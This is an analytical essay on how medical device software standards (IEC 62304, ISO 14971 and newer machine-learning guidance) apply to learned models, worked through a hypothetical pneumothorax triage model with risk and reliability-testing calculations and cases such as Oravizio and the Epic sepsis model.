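Clause 5.2 caused trouble even before learned models. The Johner Institute complains that it mixes requirements with design, and reports that even some large companies write the requirements document twice, once for auditors and once for developers. A team with a learned model could easily do the same. The auditors' version would contain the performance targets, while the decisions that shape the model, such as how to label a doubtful X-ray, would stay in a data scientist's notes.

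The architecture step is more useful. In *Continuous design control for machine learning in certified medical systems*, Stirbu, Granlund and Mikkonen (2022) treat the whole model as one software unit. They would either package it as a library inside an application or run it as a separate service that other parts call over a network. Either way, the model has a fixed interface, and engineers can put ordinary code before or after it, for instance to reject an X-ray of a hand.

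If the model is a unit, however, a manufacturer of class C software must write a detailed design for it. The Johner Institute doubts that this makes sense even for ordinary code, since a design normally divides something into parts and a unit has none. The draft second edition it reviewed keeps the requirement. For the pneumothorax model, the team can describe the network's layers, the image size and the training settings. A programmer could write the pump's overdose check from its design, but a network built from this description would flag X-rays more or less at random until somebody trained it.

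The unit checks have a similar weakness, because code that passes them with trained weights would also pass with random ones. The checks include the order of events, the flow of data and control, fault handling, memory management and the initial values of variables, according to LDRA, which sells software testing tools. Hand-written code often goes wrong in these places, and the code that runs the network can too.

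Integration testing gives the tester an exact expected result, which is rare with a learned model. Stirbu and colleagues propose storing the test data with the model and running them again once the model is inside the product. If an X-ray scored 0.83 on the data scientists' computers, it should score 0.83 in the device, apart from rounding. A larger difference would reveal a mismatch in image brightness or the wrong weights file. But because the expected result comes from the model itself, the test will not catch errors the model was already making before installation.

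For system testing, the manufacturer needs tests based on the requirements. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a study of requirements-based testing for neural networks, notes that requirements are hard to state formally when the inputs are images. The manufacturer can link a test on 2,000 labelled X-rays to its target of 95% sensitivity, but the result is only an estimate of an error rate.

The title of the test report can also mislead. Stirbu and colleagues warn that data scientists sometimes use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development, which is not what regulators mean by it. A report headed "validation" might therefore give results on the same images that the team used to choose between candidate models, and those results would overstate how well the chosen model performs.

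### Why no line runs from a requirement to the weights

The pump's traceability records ran from a hazardous situation to a requirement, a design, a few lines of code and a test. For the pneumothorax model, the records would start with "patient with a collapsed lung waits in the routine queue", continue to the requirement to flag 95% of such X-rays, and end with a test report. The training process comes between the requirement and the test report, and the records can't trace the requirement through it.

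After each batch of X-rays, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts almost all the weights at once. Each weight is the result of thousands of small corrections, from X-rays with and without chest drains and from large and small pneumothoraces. No group of weights implements the 95% requirement. Nobody gave the training program that requirement, and it only reduced the error on the labels.

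A manufacturer could still fill in the records by linking every requirement to the same weights file. But a reviewer could then no longer use the records to spot a requirement that nobody had implemented, or code that no requirement called for.

The threshold is an exception, because it is in the surrounding code. If a hospital wants fewer missed cases, the manufacturer can lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 and know exactly what will change. The software will now flag X-rays that score between 0.4 and 0.5 and treat all others as before. But nobody can trace why the model gives a particular X-ray a score of 0.45.

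Aviation has the same problem with DO-178C, its standard for aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) cites CoDANN II, a report on certifying neural networks for aviation, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper itself adds that a trained network does not reliably produce the same output for the same input, but a locked medical model does.

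Teams can, however, trace where the weights came from. Suppose training run 212 produced version 1.3 of the pneumothorax model from version 7 of the dataset, and the team released the model on the basis of test report 41. If a hospital finds that it mislabelled 300 X-rays, the manufacturer can look up which dataset versions include them, which runs used those versions, and which customers have the resulting models. If version 1.3 misses many cases on X-rays from portable machines, the team can work backwards and check how many such X-rays were in its training data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to list and verify everything that went into an item and everything that came out of it.

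These records are harder to keep than those for ordinary software, which anyone can rebuild identically from the same source files. According to the same paper, a team has to record its data and settings, the state of the training algorithm, the arrangement of the hardware, and the thresholds and criteria it used to choose the released model from the candidates.

Several recent proposals would make this more systematic. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), which concerns models that inspect medical devices in the factory, recommends a specification sheet for each dataset that lists the number of images in each class, the camera set-up, the instructions given to labellers, and any sources of bias. *AI Model Passport* (2025) proposes collecting such information automatically for health care models. But according to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), existing tools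 generally don't record how training used each sample. A team might therefore know that its dataset contained a mislabelled skull X-ray without knowing whether training had used it.

Even with complete records, a team could only reconstruct how it made the model, not establish why one particular X-ray received a low score. For a pattern of errors, the team can use the records to look for a possible cause, such as too few portable X-rays, and test it by adding more and retraining.

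### Wrong outputs, retraining and risk controls

Suppose a radiologist reports that the device left a large pneumothorax in the routine queue. Under clause 9, the manufacturer has to investigate the problem and verify that any correction solves it. The engineers run the X-ray again and get a score of 0.31, which is below the threshold. They check the surrounding code and find that the image reached the model intact.

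With the pump, an investigation like this would normally end at a faulty line of code. The model has no such line, and because the target allows some misses, a single miss doesn't clearly show that the device has failed to meet its requirements. Only a pattern of misses could show that the model is worse than the manufacturer stated, so searching for trends is much more important than it was for the pump.

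The team could lower the threshold to 0.3, but this would increase false alarms among all patients. It could also collect similar X-rays and retrain the model, which would change nearly all the weights. Suppose the old model missed 50 of the 1,000 pneumothoraces in the test data. The new model finds 30 of those 50 but misses 20 others that the old model found. Sensitivity has risen from 95% to 96%, so the new model looks better by the official target, but patients like the 20 newly missed ones are worse off. The team did not choose these patients and will not know about them if it compares only the two percentages.

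Verifying the correction is also difficult. If the team adds the reported X-ray to the training data, the new model will probably flag it, but perhaps only because it has memorised that image. To find out whether the model has improved on X-rays of that type, the team needs to test it on others that were not in the training data.

During maintenance under clause 6, the pump's developers could use traceability to find which tests to repeat after a change. Retraining a model can change any of its outputs, so the team has to repeat every test. This is practical because the tests are mostly automated. But if the team reuses the same test images for each version, it will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those images, and the results will gradually become less reliable. In the United States, manufacturers can agree on some kinds of retraining with the FDA in advance, but they still have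 to test each new version.

How well risk management under clause 7 works also depends on where the control is. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that each risk control is in place and effective. An engineer can verify both for a check that rejects X-rays of hands. Suppose the control is instead to add 5,000 X-rays of untreated patients to the training data, so that the model relies less on chest drains. The engineer can confirm that the images were added, but can find out whether they helped only by testing the model on other untreated patients, and the test will show only their average effect. NSF adds that manufacturers with poor records of model development will struggle to identify the causes of risks or justify their choice of controls.

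Good test results do not reduce the required work. Jama Software notes that reliability arguments and field history do not affect the safety class. A model that finds 99% of pneumothoraces is therefore in the same class as one that finds 80%, even though measured performance is the main evidence available for a learned model.

Configuration management still works almost unchanged on a learned model, and it also helps when a manufacturer buys a model from another company. Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues (2021) argue in *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* that such a model counts as software of unknown provenance (SOUP), so the usual duties for such components would apply, including a review of the supplier's list of known defects. They also call for documentation of the input data, the algorithm and the output decisions, and for integration tests on the supplier's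 validation data where available.

These conditions are sensible, but the list of defects would contain a different kind of information for a learned model. The supplier of an operating system can often describe a bug and say when it occurs, whereas the supplier of a pneumothorax model could at best list the types of X-ray on which the model does badly, and only those that someone had thought to check.

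### Oravizio and the Finnish projects

Few manufacturers have published accounts of how they took a learned model through certification. One of the most detailed accounts describes Oravizio, made by the Finnish software company Solita. Oravizio estimates a patient's risk before a hip or knee replacement, with separate models for infection within one year, repeat surgery within two years, and death within two years.

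*Towards Regulatory-Compliant MLOps* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2021) describes how Solita and a specialist hospital developed Oravizio from more than 30,000 patient records. The developers used statistical methods and clinical knowledge to select a limited number of the records' 750-plus variables, which included age, medication and laboratory values. They trained several types of model on data from 2008 to 2015 and tested them on data from 2016 to 2018. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, performed best. Oravizio received its CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU, with its models locked.

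Solita's software process complied with IEC 62304, and the paper describes it as state of the art. But data scientists developed the models in a research project inside the hospital's closed computer system, doing every step at least partly by hand and running scripts on local machines. They shared the scripts with Solita through a version control system but handed over the trained models through a network drive. So the part of Oravizio that calculates the risks came largely from outside the company's certified process, and the product still obtained its certificate. This is perhaps the clearest practical evidence of how little the standard covers model development.

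Oravizio also had advantages that the pneumothorax model lacks. Its team chose a model that it could explain, with few inputs, and the medical literature had already established most of their links to surgical risk. If such a model treated an established risk factor as protective, a surgeon could notice and object. The pneumothorax model receives about a million pixels, none of which has a known individual link to a collapsed lung.

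Retraining on 45,000 records later improved Oravizio's models somewhat, so the team designed an automatic pipeline to retrain them within the hospital. The pipeline fetches new data, checks their format and values, and stops for manual review if it finds an anomaly. It then trains a model, measures its performance on reserved data and compares the results with the last accepted model's. Solita receives the model and a report, and authorised staff decide whether to release it. This design solves the handover problem and removes much of the manual work. But comparing overall figures would not reveal a group like the 20 newly missed patients in the example above.

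In their 2022 paper, Stirbu and colleagues added a system of reviews. Software developers commonly submit each change as a "pull request", which colleagues examine before it becomes part of the product. In the paper's system, pull requests also cover data and models, risk and quality managers join the reviewers, and each request links to a requirement. The developers also fill in a model card, a structured document that describes the intended use, the data sources, why the data are considered sufficient, the risks and the test results. A program can then turn the card into reports for assessors.

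An assessor could see who approved each change and on what evidence. But the reviewers could not read a change in the weights as they would a changed line of code, so they would have to rely on the model card and the test results. The proposal was also a prototype based on Oravizio that nobody had used in industry, and it largely left out data preparation.

In *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024) propose a model of the whole product lifecycle. They recognise that some risks are not visible in the code and that code review may not fully assess a learned model, so they recommend statistical verification and peer review of the data and the model's architecture.

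Solita had developed an earlier version in a joint project of Finnish companies and research organisations. The project's final report, *Agile and Holistic Medical Software Development* (Lähteenmäki, Ahola and colleagues, 2023), compares data to the raw material of a manufactured product and calls for monitoring changes in the data during use. The 2024 paper includes no formal evaluation, so it remains unknown whether teams that follow this lifecycle produce safer devices or get through certification more easily.

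In the project report, a notified body's comments on machine learning were mostly about understanding the design, such as whether the model continued to learn during use, how transparent the datasets were, and how the manufacturer had evaluated performance. These questions are not about code, and IEC 62304 provides little help in answering them. Lähteenmäki and colleagues complain that the lack of specific guidelines and harmonised standards leaves manufacturers without a shared understanding of how to comply.

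More recent work has produced further proposals, but little evidence from certified products. *Towards Ensuring Responsible AI for Medical Device Certification* (Mallardi, Quaranta and colleagues, 2025) sets out requirements for a system that would automatically check compliance, generate documents and monitor models. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes AI-HEART, which analyses recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Its developers keep requirements, designs, risk analyses and test cases under version control, in line with device software standards, but have not yet submitted the system to regulators.

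### In defence of the standard

The IEC left validation to other standards, so it is unfair to blame IEC 62304 for not proving that a model is clinically correct. In a 2014 companion report, the IEC describes following agreed development practices as only "one way" of achieving safe software.

The standard also helps prevent faults that would make even an excellent model dangerous. A device could attach a score to the wrong patient, keep using old weights after an update, or stop analysing images without alerting anyone. Requirements, tests and version control are good at catching such faults, and machine learning does not make them rarer. It is hard to say how many faults these practices prevent in learned devices, because none of the Finnish studies compared products made with and without the standard.

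Records of development arguably matter more for learned models than for ordinary software. *AI software life cycle specification* (2023), from a working group of the International Telecommunication Union, argues that quality processes will significantly affect the performance of models whose workings are hard to inspect. NSF gives a more specific reason. Manufacturers often build a prototype outside their quality system and write the specifications afterwards, which is acceptable for ordinary software because people can understand the finished product. With a learned model, a reviewer cannot tell from the weights why the team excluded 4,000 X-rays or rejected a different type of network, so the team has to write down its reasons at the time.

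This is a good argument for examining the process, but the process needs to differ somewhat from the one in IEC 62304, which has no clause on selecting, labelling or dividing data. The ITU working group keeps the existing steps and recommends adding a data plan that covers everything from data collection to use of the model. A manufacturer can write such a plan voluntarily, but an assessor who checks only for conformity with IEC 62304 has no reason to ask for it.

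## Can risk analysis and testing replace the missing specification?

Nobody can write down the right output for every X-ray, but a manufacturer can test the pneumothorax model on labelled X-rays to measure how often it is wrong. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to estimate how much harm those errors will do. With the error rates and the harm estimate, the manufacturer can decide whether the model is good enough to release. This provides less than a specification would, and it helps only if the manufacturer has tested the groups that matter.

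### The risk of a missed collapsed lung

Analysts start from the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital running the model on children when the manufacturer built it for adults. For each hazardous situation they find, many split the probability of harm (P), as in the pump example, into P1, the chance that the situation arises, and P2, the chance that it then leads to harm. *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by van Vroonhoven, who led the standard's working group, describes the split as helpful but not mandatory.

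For the pneumothorax model, the main hazardous situation is a patient with a collapsed lung waiting in the routine queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, that the model misses 10% of those, and that 4% of the missed patients come to serious harm while they wait. P1, the probability of the hazardous situation, is then 0.02 × 0.10, or 1 in 500 X-rays. P, the probability of serious harm, is 1/500 × 0.04, or 1 in 12,500. A hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year could expect four such injuries a year.

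Most of those injuries would have happened without the device, because the same patients would have waited in the same queue. But the device makes a missed patient wait longer. If it also flags 10% of the X-rays without a pneumothorax, it flags about 12 of every 100 X-rays. On average, half of those 12 would have been ahead of the missed patient anyway, so the patient waits for about six extra readings, or 18 minutes at three minutes each. A careful analyst would separate this extra delay from the existing wait and consider whether radiologists will read unflagged X-rays less attentively.

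The manufacturer then rates each risk by the probability and severity of the harm. Van Vroonhoven's example is a chart with five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and four of severity, from minor to fatal. Each combination counts as negligible, unacceptable or in need of further investigation. Analysts have to enter the milder harms as well as the worst one, because a mild harm can be common enough to be the greater risk. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to design it out, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. If the risk is still too high and nothing more is practicable, the manufacturer can weigh the benefits against the remaining risk, narrow the intended use or abandon the product. Finally, it weighs all the remaining risks combined against the benefits.

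### Assuming that software fails

For ordinary software, nobody knows P1. The IEC therefore advised in 2009 that analysts should mostly judge risks from software faults by severity alone. Its 2006 standard had gone further and told manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that software would fail to meet its specification. The Johner Institute applies this assumption literally to a program that displays prescriptions. The analyst would have to assume that the program always shows the wrong drug and that many patients take it, so almost no such product could have an acceptable risk.

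The 2015 text uses the assumption only to choose the safety class. This is sensible because it stops manufacturers from using a failure probability they cannot support to justify doing less work. Elsewhere in the risk analysis they may use realistic figures, but these are hard to find. The Johner Institute suggests at most one failure in 100 uses for new software that has been developed and tested well, and a rate at least ten times lower for software with a good record in use. These are rules of thumb without a derivation. Counting defects does not help much either. By one estimate the institute cites, Windows XP contained more than a million defects, yet it ran for an average of 300 hours between failures.

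A learned model has an advantage here because it is wrong often enough for its manufacturer to count the errors. The manufacturer of the pneumothorax model can therefore put a measured number into P1, while the maker of a pump has to guess because no similar count exists for undiscovered faults in the pump's code. The code surrounding the model has the same problem as the pump's code, since nobody can measure how often an undiscovered fault in the code that reverses the greys will affect patients.

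### One hundred missed cases

Suppose the manufacturer tests the model on X-rays from 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax and it flags 900, a sensitivity of 90%. Of these patients, 600 already have a chest drain, and the model misses 24 of them, a sensitivity of 96%. It misses 76 of the 400 patients without a drain, a sensitivity of 81%. These numbers are invented, but Oakden-Rayner's team found the same pattern in a real model.

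The two groups also differ in P2. A patient with a drain is already under treatment, so perhaps one missed case in 1,000 leads to serious harm. Among patients without a drain, one missed case in 20 might. The expected number of injuries is then 24/1,000 + 76/20, or about 3.8, with more than 99% from the patients without a drain. The table adds two other invented versions of the model, tested on the same patients.

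| Version | Missed with a drain (of 600) | Missed without a drain (of 400) | Overall sensitivity | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 76 | 90% | 3.8 |
| B | 4 | 86 | 91% | 4.3 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 88% | 3.1 |

A manufacturer that went by overall sensitivity would choose version B, which does the most harm, and reject version C, which does the least. The right choice depends on P2, which has to come from clinical studies or doctors' judgement because it cannot be estimated from the X-rays. Different values of P2 could change the ranking of the versions.

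Risk analysis does better here than a bare performance target. Van Vroonhoven emphasises that analysts should assess each hazardous situation as a separate risk. A team that follows this advice would list "untreated patient waits" and "treated patient waits" separately, and would then need an error rate for each. But the team has to know that drains matter before it can separate the two.

The overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. In an emergency department where only 5% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, version A would find 0.05 × 96% + 0.95 × 81%, or about 82% of cases, even though its sensitivity within each group is unchanged. A hospital that bought it for its 90% sensitivity would miss more cases than it expected.

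### How well can a test measure an error rate?

The figures of 96% and 81% are estimates. Suppose the model flags all 300 X-rays with a large pneumothorax in a test. It may still miss some in future, so the manufacturer needs an upper bound on the true miss rate. If the model misses each case independently with probability p, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher miss rate would make a perfect result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

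By the statistical rule of three, if a model misses none of n positive cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. For 300 cases, the bound is 1%. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer needs 3,000 cases without a miss, and for 1 in 10,000 it needs 30,000. If 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, the manufacturer would have to search 1.5 million X-rays to find 30,000 cases. One miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test needs over 50% more cases to support the same claim.

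Sensitivity is usually hard to measure precisely in small groups of patients. If a model finds 900 of 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 88% to 92%. Now suppose 40 of the patients without a drain were X-rayed on a portable machine, and the model found 32 of them. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but the interval is roughly 65% to 90%, so the model could be missing a third of these patients or only a tenth. Narrowing the interval to five points on either side would take about 250 cases.

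Dividing the data further quickly leaves few cases in each group. If a manufacturer splits its 1,000 cases by whether a drain is present, by large or small pneumothorax and by four types of X-ray machine, it has 16 groups with an average of about 62 cases. Each group's 95% interval also has a 5% chance of excluding the true value, so with 16 separate groups there is a 56% chance that at least one does.

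These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 40 portable X-rays came from ten patients with four images each, and the model tended to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test would be closer to ten trials than 40. With eight of ten patients correct, the interval would run from 49% to 94%. Running the same X-ray again adds no information, because a locked model will give the same output. Tuning the model repeatedly against one test set also makes the calculated interval too optimistic.

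The other assumption is that the test cases represent the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that the reliability of conventional programs also depends on the environment, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its failure rate in another. Testing a model on more X-rays from the same hospital therefore won't establish how often it will fail at a different one.

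Wrong labels also limit what testing can show. If the reference standard is wrong for 1% of the X-rays, the manufacturer cannot use it to confirm a miss rate of 0.01%, because nearly all the apparent misses would be errors in the labels. Better labels take a lot of expert time. Three radiologists spending a minute each on 30,000 X-rays would need 1,500 hours in total, while a computer might run the model on all of them in an afternoon.

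### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, another 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli examined ways around this problem. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. At that failure rate, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

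Extrapolating from the faults already found can still leave an impractical amount of testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Such extrapolations also usually assume that repairs introduce no new faults. This is doubtful for ordinary code and more doubtful for retraining, which can make a model miss cases it used to detect.

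Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately, so that one version could correct another. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two of them will almost never fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

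The same reasoning applies to a model and a radiologist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 pneumothoraces are clear and 200 are faint, and that the model and the radiologist each miss 2.5% of the clear ones and 40% of the faint ones. Each misses 100 cases, or 10%. They would both miss about 33 of the same cases, even if their errors were independent within each group. A manufacturer that multiplied the two overall miss rates might expect only ten. The Johner Institute points out that manufacturers have to verify risk controls that depend on people, usually through usability tests, so they cannot assume that the radiologist will catch what the model misses.

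Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how far someone with no prior knowledge can trust a perfect test record. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so 1,000 faultless hours give only an even chance of another 1,000. A similar formula applies to development methods. If all of the last n products made by a method met their reliability target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. This formula assumes that the products are equally likely to succeed, which Littlewood and Strigini consider optimistic.

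A good development process justifies at most a modest claim about a product's reliability, and only if there are records of how reliable earlier products were. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related systems, still could not agree on what following it showed about a product's reliability. They suggested that good development practice is better evidence that a program contains no dangerous fault than that it fails at a particular low rate. Good practice is therefore weak evidence for a learned model, because the manufacturer already knows that the model makes mistakes.

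None of this rules out measuring reliability in general. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, about 16 days of testing could show that a system meets even the aviation requirement if it receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. Littlewood and Strigini denied in 2011 that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made long tests more practical, so doubts about whether the test itself was correct had become more important.

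### Which medical devices need very low failure rates?

The pneumothorax model does not need anything close to the aviation figure because it acts once per X-ray, a radiologist reads every image later, and the people it assists make many errors themselves. The specialists in the study by Nakamura and colleagues missed about a third of the pneumothoraces visible on CT. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the total risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. Testing a few thousand well-chosen cases can provide useful evidence for devices like these.

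The requirement would be much stricter if hospitals stopped reading the X-rays that the model doesn't flag. A missed patient would then go home undiagnosed, and the manufacturer might have to show that the model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 large pneumothoraces. By the rule of three, this would take a test on 3,000 such cases without a miss. The test would be expensive but possible, at least for hospitals similar to those that supplied the X-rays.

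Devices that treat patients continuously need a much lower error rate per decision. A learned model that sets a patient's insulin dose every five minutes, with nobody checking, makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If 1 in 100,000 were dangerous, each patient would receive about one dangerous dose a year. To show that the rate is below one dangerous dose per 100 patient-years, a manufacturer would have to observe 300 patients for a year without one, which an ordinary clinical trial could do. To show fewer than one death per 100,000 patient-years, it would need 300,000 patient-years without a death, which no manufacturer could collect before release.

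The practical answer is to design the device so that no single learned component has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For the insulin model, a short conventional program could block any dose above a limit the doctor sets. That program can have a complete specification, like the pump's overdose check. It would stop a large overdose but not a dose within the limit that is wrong for the patient at that moment.

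### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

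*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUC was only 0.63. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reported that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

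Chance cannot explain the gap across so many hospital stays. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use, is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. A member of the team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had used a different reference standard, identifying sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

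They may also have differed in which warnings they counted. The Michigan team left out warnings that came after a clinician had already intervened. Like the flags on patients with a chest drain, these warnings are correct but too late to help. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many studies of sepsis models judge each patient by the highest score during the stay, a method that could easily count a late warning as a success. The same paper reports that the model's AUC across external validations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches the top of Epic's range. Differences in method may explain part of this spread too.

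Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This looks like a large improvement, though the hospitals differed from those in 2021. Results still varied considerably between institutions, and staff faced many false alarms. The researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

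Part of that variation could arise even if the model worked equally well everywhere. If a hypothetical model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, 29% of its warnings would be correct at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, but only 10% would be correct where 2% have it. The manufacturer therefore cannot give one figure for how often a warning is correct, because it depends on how common sepsis is among each hospital's patients.

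### Hazards that nobody listed

Measuring again can correct a wrong risk estimate, but there is no estimate to correct for a hazard that nobody thought of. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check that they have dealt with every hazardous situation they identified. According to van Vroonhoven, this check does not cover situations they missed, which they have to look for in reports and other information once the device is on sale.

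A test set might include such a hazard by chance. Suppose a new type of implant makes the model miss any pneumothorax beside it, and that one in 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax has the implant. A random sample of 1,000 pneumothorax cases has a 37% chance of including none of these patients. If it includes one, the model will miss that case, and the manufacturer will see 101 misses instead of 100. The manufacturer would discover the problem only if someone examined the missed X-rays and noticed the implant. A manufacturer that already knew about the implant could collect 50 such X-rays and find the problem in a day.

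Other hazards come from how people use the model. For example, a hospital might find that the model flags most of the urgent cases and decide to leave all unflagged X-rays until the morning. The model's sensitivity would stay the same, but a patient it missed would now wait all night instead of an hour. P2 would rise, and no test on stored X-rays could reveal the increase. The ISO's draft guidance on machine learning sensibly recommends including someone who knows the clinical workflow in the risk management team.

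Conventional software also has unlisted hazards, and the IEC counts unforeseen responses to inputs among the typical faults of such software. The pump's engineers noticed at the design stage that no requirement covered a drug without a stored maximum, but nobody can discover that the pneumothorax model doesn't account for an implant by reading its weights.

Some risk controls work without anyone knowing the cause of an error. The manufacturer could add a few lines of conventional code that move any X-ray to the top of the list once it has waited two hours. This would limit the delay whether the model missed the patient because of an implant, a faint pneumothorax or a fault in the image file. It would also keep unflagged X-rays from being left overnight, provided a radiologist was on duty. It would not save a patient whose condition became critical within the first two hours.

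## What do the newer machine-learning standards add?

ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 leave the manufacturer to decide how to collect X-rays, who should label them and which groups of patients to test the model on. Standards bodies and regulators have begun to write documents about these decisions, but most are advisory or unfinished.

| Document | Subject | Stage in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
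| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Risk management for learned models | Published June 2026 | Advice |
| IEC 62304, second edition | Software lifecycle | Committee draft | None yet |
| IMDRF N88 | Good machine learning practice | Published January 2025 | Advice |
| IEC 63450 | Testing of AI-enabled devices | Draft for vote | None yet |
| IEC 63524 | Performance tests for lung-image software | Draft for vote | None yet |
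| EU AI Act | Duties for makers of high-risk AI | In force, but the duties for devices start later | Law |

### Risk management for learned models

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which follows the structure of ISO 14971 and adds guidance for learned models. In the final draft, ISO states that the document neither creates a new risk management process nor expands the requirements of ISO 14971. An assessor therefore has no grounds to fault a manufacturer just for departing from the guidance, although the departure might breach ISO 14971 itself.

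Much of the final draft helps manufacturers identify hazards. It has eight pages on the risk management process and 19 pages of annexes, 14 of which give examples of hazards and help manufacturers find their own. This seems a good use of space, because a team that has never heard of the chest-drain problem will not think to test for it. The advice on estimating risk fills less than a page, so the manufacturer still has to work out how often a missed case leads to harm.

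ISO distinguishes a model's acceptance criteria, which manufacturers should set at the start, from the criteria for acceptable risk. For the pneumothorax model, an acceptance criterion might be 90% sensitivity in patients without a chest drain, and a criterion for acceptable risk might be no more than one serious injury in 10,000 X-rays. The model could meet the first and fail the second if a hospital left unflagged X-rays until the morning, because more of the missed patients would come to harm. Guidance written for every kind of learned device cannot provide either number.

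The definition of bias also leaves much to the manufacturer's judgment. ISO defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others, and a prediction counts as treatment. Read literally, this makes even a perfect pneumothorax model biased, since it treats X-rays with a collapsed lung differently from the rest. ISO therefore calls problematic bias "unwanted bias", and the manufacturer has to decide which differences are unwanted. If a model finds 96% of cases with a drain and 81% of those without, the difference is clearly unwanted. It is less clear whether a model should find small pneumothoraces as reliably as large ones, because many small ones need no drain.

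ISO's test for overfitting would miss the drain problem. A model overfits when it matches its training data too closely and then does badly on new data. One cause ISO gives is learning from features that do not generalise, and a chest drain is arguably such a feature. ISO says manufacturers can detect overfitting from a significant difference between the errors on training data and on test data. But if all the X-rays come from the same hospitals, drains will be about equally common in both sets. The model could find 91% of the cases in the training data and 90% in the test data, and still do badly on untreated patients.

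ISO 14971 already requires competent staff. The new guidance adds that competence can include knowing what the data "actually mean in clinical practice". This knowledge may prevent some labelling errors. Suppose a radiologist writes "no change since yesterday" in the X-ray report of a patient whose lung had already collapsed (a pneumothorax). A program that searches reports for the word "pneumothorax" would label this X-ray as normal. Someone who reads such reports every day would probably anticipate the error, but a data scientist might not.

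Another annex covers devices with some autonomy, meaning those that can choose a treatment and carry it out with little or no action by a user. It is more relevant to a model that sets insulin doses than to one that reorders a radiologist's list. The document does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so the maker of a model that drafts a report on each X-ray needs other guidance on how to apply ISO 14971.

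### When will the second edition of IEC 62304 appear?

The software company Critical Software announced in *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the new edition would arrive on 12 August 2026 and that the final draft stage had begun in May. The official records do not support this. The Serbian standards institute's copy of the IEC project record (ISS, *Health software*) still lists the project at the committee-draft stage, which comes before the draft for vote and the final draft. The German standards institute's record (DIN, *Health software*) lists it as a project begun in August 2025.

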